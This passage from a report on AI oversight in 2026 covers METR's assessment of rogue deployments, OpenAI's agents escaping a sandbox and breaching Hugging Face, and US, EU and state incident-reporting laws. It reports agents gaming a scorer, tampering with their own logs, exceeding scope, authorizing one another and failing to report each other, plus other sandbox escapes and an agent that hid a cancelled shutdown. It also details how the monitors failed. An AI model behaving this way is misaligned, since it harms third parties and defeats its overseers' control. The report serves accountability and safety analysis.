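The agent has about a 13 per cent chance of staying hidden. If it gets each decision right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Real investigators would miss some mistakes, but the example shows why a fairly small improvement in reliability could take agents from hopeless to competent at staying hidden. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

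Under most of the official definitions, a small rogue deployment that a company could find and shut down would not be a loss of control, because the path to regaining control is clear. A highly robust rogue deployment would come much closer to meeting those definitions. Both would count as a loss of control under a plain reading of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

### The terms the companies agreed to

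The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. If six companies had started and the two with the weakest monitoring had left, the public report would have described the other four without indicating that any had withdrawn.

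Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. It removed a number of interesting supporting details without noting the removals. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes after their comments, for accuracy or to add information.

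METR is unusually open about its own incentives. It depends on good working relationships with the companies it assesses, and it says this affected the pilot's design and individual decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. One commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

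METR still stands by its findings. It had more direct access and more editorial independence than in previous outside evaluations, and it says companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also says the breadth of the evidence let it put a limit on the risk without caveats that its earlier projects needed.

These are reasonable grounds, though readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. A wish to stay on good terms with the companies would make METR's conclusions milder, so it gives little reason to doubt that agents could start small rogue deployments. The claim that agents could not make these deployments robust is more open to doubt, because a withheld incident or an undisclosed weakness could overturn it.

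Secure AI Now attributes these limits to voluntary cooperation rather than to METR's design, and calls on Congress to make such assessments compulsory. A legal duty would prevent companies from withdrawing quietly, but it would not by itself settle what they may redact, since they could still cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold evidence.

### What has happened since May

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By late November, its *Updates* page listed no second Frontier Risk Report, but the page also omits the first, so this is only weak evidence that no second report had been published. METR has published several narrower pieces of work, including an investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, much as Rein had at Anthropic. METR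 also warned that month that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. If agents learn to do this, the most reassuring fact about the 44 incidents will no longer hold. METR urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team deeper access, similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff now work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, 春夏冬 (2026) reported for a Japanese news site in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

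Anthropic did have a veto over a lighter review that METR had begun under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's own internal report as evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but when companies can veto reviews, readers never learn about the ones they blocked.

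The first major results of the deeper access came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw more of Anthropic's evidence than before and could share its main conclusions about risk freely. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, outsiders could check less of the basis for METR's conclusions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

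Ajeya Cotra, who led the May report with Hjalmar Wijk, had argued in September for the opposite balance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing evidence partly because it lets outside scientists judge the evaluators. If assessors publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. Published evidence also lets rival companies learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately.

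Cotra also doubts that assessors should concentrate on checking companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around safety claims, which evaluators inside the company would try to verify or falsify. Apollo warns that this work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Cotra's approach can start before developers make claims precise enough to test, while Apollo's depends on them. But Cotra's depends more heavily on permission to publish, which Anthropic withheld for much of the evidence in November.

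## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. Two months earlier, METR had concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not hide large ones from an active investigation. Hundreds of agents worked together for days in the July incident, and nobody at OpenAI was investigating for most of that time.

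The two fullest accounts, both published on 26 August, are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote the METR report.

### The test and its sandbox

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how much a model could help an attacker and what safeguards the model needs before release. For these tests, OpenAI switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they would hide what the model can do.

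The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and the agents were supposed to work separately. But they needed to install software packages, which they got from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. Every agent could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet to fetch packages.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but without the safeguards it usually has.

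Many of the tasks had no proper solution. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

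(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

### Warnings from May to early July

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May, an agent could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and it tried unsuccessfully to access the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the internet access.

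Training sometimes rewarded this kind of resourcefulness. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a positive score. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that such probing had become more common over the run.

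On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to get into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July, found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and shut it down. OpenAI then rebuilt it, withdrew the login all the agents shared, and blocked the flaw they had used. The rebuild also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

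### From a message board to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas to what became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

The agents divided up the work, set up mailboxes, and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing a risky step. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one proposed a high-stakes action and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

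The agents were all trying to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their flags on the first day. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected. They also tried to tamper with records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, although OpenAI says that the logs its graders and monitors rely on were unaffected.

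Agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold solutions, records of earlier attempts or clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, including credentials for the company's live systems. By that afternoon, another agent was running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. About 700 agents took part in all.

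In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of connected machines. OpenAI's report lists what they reached by 13 July:

- They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, and took full control of at least one underlying machine.
- They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the staff messaging platform and the company's private network.
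- They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.
- They changed one private repository and proposed an edit to its code, but the edit never went into use.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models, datasets and applications it hosts for the public.

The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI intervened. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

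### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then tried to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran an openly available model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when such work would usually take days.

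On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. The company didn't know which model was responsible, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had regained control of Artifactory using material that earlier agents had left there.

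The link between the incidents emerged almost by accident on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already done so, and that OpenAI then realized both companies were looking at the same incident. Hugging Face had ended the attack a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

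Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). His statement leaves open who is liable for the damage and whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report it.

### Why oversight failed

People at OpenAI saw part of the problem three times before the intrusion. In late May, a team noticed the message board but did not trigger a wider response. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew about the board and let the run continue. On 5 July, responders fixed a security flaw, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

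The repair on 5 July was a poor remedy because the agents still had impossible tasks, a shared package store and a habit of looking for ways around limits. They found a new route to the internet within a day of the restart. The same repair would have been reasonable after an ordinary break-in, where closing the hole usually removes the danger. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

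The most useful monitors for these tests would have been automated ones that read models' written reasoning. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they did not cover these tests. In May, METR had described written reasoning as the main obstacle to a rogue deployment, and these agents did write out their plans. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope".

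None of the agents reported the others. METR's scan of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered alerting people but did not. Some thought reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no way to do it, and the sandbox had no obvious channel for telling a person that something was wrong.

OpenAI makes three claims about what its other safeguards would have done:

- With the software and standing instructions that its customers' versions use, models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.
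- Its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tried on.
- Its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

All three come from experiments that OpenAI ran after the incident, and METR did not check them. The first is less reassuring when there are many agents. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would have remained, and a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way in. But a smaller group would have shared fewer discoveries, so the attack might well have stalled.

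The third claim has a different weakness, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident to recognize this kind of behaviour, and a known event is easier to catch in a replay than a new one is as it happens. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the intrusion, but the people who received it decided to let the run continue.

### What OpenAI changed

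OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down every workload using models from the research model's family. On 29 July it found one more version still in use. The company locked away the model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

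OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run inside separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, and it has removed Artifactory from that research environment. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

A new rule for severe alerts is the change most relevant to the failure of 27 June. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the staff on call needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

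OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when it is stuck. It is training models to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. As with any retraining, outsiders cannot easily judge whether this works.

### What METR and Redwood could check

Much of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from a short investigation by METR, whose team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI and METR set the questions jointly, but OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July. METR says it formally began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later.

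That period does not include the first message boards in May or the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's remedies are adequate. METR had no access to the research model, so it could not test how the model would behave in other conditions. OpenAI's account is the only one available on those subjects.

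Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process, so METR used AI agents to do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had misleadingly described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out.

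OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The counts of agents and messages are the most reliable findings. METR took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agents that wrote them. From this it estimates that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the main board. Many transcripts are incomplete, so METR believes it has a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there. Its conclusions about motives and concealment are weaker because they depend on one AI model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

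### Loss of control or reward hacking

OpenAI has interpreted the incident in two ways. In its August post, the company calls it a "warning shot" and says that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models. In the same post, it describes agents cheating on their tasks as a primary cause. In its first disclosure, OpenAI had called the models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

The evidence on motive supports the second reading, that the intrusion was reward hacking in a badly sealed test environment. METR had its analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

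| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people, as opposed to automated checks. Neither report describes an agent resisting shutdown.

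The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, removed the filters, set some impossible tasks, and allowed far more reasoning than it allows in its products. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board.

Reward hacking explains other facts less well. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the other agents. One agreed to end its run when others urged it to do so for the information this would provide, even though it still had a very large budget left. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it thought, as some did, that its score was already lost.

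The agents also accepted authorization from one another. When one hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. Many others recognized that the attack was out of scope but carried on. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. These exchanges are the strongest evidence for calling the incident a loss of control, because human instructions no longer determined what the agents did.

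The two readings are compatible. Reward hacking explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and loss of control describes how little say people had over the attack. The readings are connected by the instrumental argument, under which an agent with a modest goal will seek access and resources as a means to it. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed interest in credentials and infrastructure for general use, although the final goal of most of them was only to pass a test.

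The incident meets some definitions of loss of control but not others. It falls under a plain reading of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the agents went beyond their intended scope. It does not meet the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report* or the Singapore Consensus, because Hugging Face shut the agents out within days and OpenAI could end the runs once it decided to. Apollo Research's scale fits the case badly. Losses below $1.4 billion would make the intrusion a "deviation", which people can supposedly stop easily and at little cost, and neither company has put a figure on its losses in these reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels fit better. Level 4 includes systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms, and these agents did both.

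METR's judgement from May also holds up fairly well. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents about a day after it began a serious investigation, so the agents could not stay hidden once people were looking. But METR had expected only small rogue deployments to be feasible at that time, and this one involved hundreds of agents. It was also an unusual rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started every run itself but did not know what the agents were doing.

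### Other incidents in 2026

Several other incidents in 2026 suggest that similar behaviour is not rare elsewhere, so the poor isolation of OpenAI's sandbox probably does not fully explain the intrusion.

In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped from a sandbox after a tester told it to try. The escape was therefore evidence of the model's ability more than of its inclination, but the model then went beyond its instructions and posted details of its method on public websites.

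OpenAI had its own warning from a model doing ordinary work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post the results of one project only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. But the project's public instructions asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them there. Earlier models had given up at that point.

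After this and similar incidents, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately and can pause the work and alert the user, then restored limited access. OpenAI announced these steps on 20 July, but access had resumed several weeks earlier, so the suspension almost certainly came before the attack on Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI had seen a persistent model break out of a sandbox to finish a task and had built a monitor for that behaviour, but it ran the cybersecurity tests without such protection.

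The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the test ran from 25 to 28 July, and the agents' attempts failed and did no known harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected such severity.

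Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters on hacking. Because the agents did not have to escape, a faulty sandbox cannot explain what they did. The article also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently disclosed cases of agents leaving their test environments and acting maliciously online.

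AISI's figures give a rough idea of how often agents take unsanctioned action, which the Hugging Face reports do not. On two hacking challenges, agents did so in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. That rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because the agents had a hacking task and no filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Readers cannot tell from these counts which model was more likely to attack a stranger's computer without knowing how many runs each had.

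## What the law requires when a model deceives or escapes its developer

OpenAI chose to disclose its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives developers' incident reports. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under state law, according to Mission Local. Whether he was right depends mostly on one clause about models that deceive their developers.

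### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have begun to. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized alteration or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury
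- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under two further conditions.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

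Only the clause on catastrophic harm requires damage on that scale. The loss-of-control clause requires only an injury to one person, such as a broken arm, and the deception clause requires no harm at all. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is more accurate than most summaries. It describes reportable incidents as those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but it leaves out deception.

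### The two conditions on deception

The deception must take place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a developer stages a scenario that tempts a model to disable a monitor and lie about it, and the model does so, the developer has nothing to report. If the model does the same during ordinary coding work, the deception meets this condition. On a plain reading, deception during a test of something else, such as mathematics, also meets it, because that test was not designed to elicit deception.

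The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that falsely tells its developer's engineers it has tested some code has deceived them but hardly changed the chance of 50 deaths. The statute gives no baseline for judging an increase, so a developer could compare the risk with that of its previous model or with its own estimate from the week before, and the two comparisons might give different answers.

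The clause also covers only deception of the developer. The report-writing agent that postponed its shutdown and hid the change deceived an administrator at a company that uses the model but did not develop it. Unless the agent also fooled the developer's monitoring, the incident would not be reportable, however serious its consequences.

### Deadlines and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

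A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

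The public would not see the reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

### The clauses and the events of July

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face intrusion, so the clauses on model weights and loss of control do not apply. The clause on catastrophic harm does not apply either. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but neither company has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion.

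The deception clause is much harder to rule out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published in July by the Institute for Law & AI and the legal site Lawfare, found each of the clause's requirements open to argument. At that time, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August accounts by OpenAI and METR partly answer that question. The agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions and to get around an expected check, which supports a finding of deception. But METR saw little sign that the agents were hiding from people, and OpenAI says its monitors' logs were unaffected. OpenAI could argue that the agents were gaming a grader, and the statute does not make clear whether a grader counts as one of the developer's controls.

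The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI, because it appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests meant to elicit deception. ExploitGym tests hacking, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not designed to involve an attack on a real company. KQED overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

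Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But these agents carried out autonomous cyberattacks and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which include warning the government about emerging capabilities before they cause a disaster.

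There is therefore a reasonable case for a duty to report, although a company that stayed silent would also have had a reasonable defence. Snow's statement does not settle the question, because it came 16 days before OpenAI and METR published the evidence of tampering and would not bind a court.

If the clause did apply, the reporting period most clearly began on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the report would have been due by 4 August. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July was not a report to Cal OES, although it contained more than the state's form requires. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

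### Duties that do not depend on an incident

Other parts of SB 53 could bring similar events to the state's attention. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They face the same $1 million penalty if they don't follow it. They must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers can submit these summaries and incident reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

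The word "any" weakens this requirement, because a company that has not assessed the risk of agents using a package store as a message board has nothing to summarize. The law separately forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against employees who work on such risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety and tell the attorney general about it.

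### New York before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision when California enacted SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

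| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer subject to penalties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Reportable without harm | Deception of the developer, under two conditions | Several kinds of failure, if they show an increased risk of critical harm | Same as SB 53 |
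| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The version the legislature passed would have fit the July events better. Its list of safety incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, both of which happened at OpenAI. The list had no exception for tests, and the state would not have had to prove deception. The state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, but the increase did not have to be "material".

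The amendments kept New York's shorter reporting deadline but dropped its broader list of critical safety incidents. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York, California and Illinois now define these incidents identically. If the developer had to report an event like July's at all, New York would therefore probably receive the report sooner than California.

Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could reveal an event that a developer had decided was not reportable, if the auditor has access to internal records. Frontier developers may bring in auditors sooner because the White House's AI task force has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest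 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

### Europe's shorter deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

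- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Under the Code, the developer reports the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. This is far more detail than the short statement California requires.

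Developers who sign the Code also have duties before anything goes wrong. Loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess. The others are harmful manipulation, offensive hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers have to set the level of risk they will accept, test the model against it, and report the results to the AI Office.

A five-day reporting deadline for the Hugging Face breach, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 25 July, and the developer would not have had to establish deception. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. Most of the agents ran on such a model, so the case for a European report rests mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The Act did not allow the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models until 2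 August.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A reporting law lets a government find out about an incident, but does not let it intervene. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the bill on 23 July, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026).

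The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
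- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The department could order a proportionate response after determining that one of these has occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most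 violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

These triggers are much lower than California's. The report-writing agent would probably meet two of them by cancelling a shutdown and hiding that it had done so, even though the damage was trivial and the person it deceived was a customer.

The bill's exception for testing, however, is much broader than SB 53's. SB 53 exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, while the bill exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) as taking place in a controlled environment, but it does not define structured testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the July breach may not qualify for a shutdown order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries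 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved an unreleased model.

A court could also reach the opposite result, because attacking Hugging Face was not part of the structured test the agents were taking, and the servers they attacked were not a controlled environment. If the exception depends on where the conduct takes place, it stopped applying when the agents left the sandbox, but if it depends on why the developer started the run, it covers the whole episode.

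A shutdown order would have come too late in July, because the attack was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The bill's rules on technical capability would not have changed the 27 June decision to let the test continue, since OpenAI could already stop the runs. The prospect of a federal investigation might have changed that decision.

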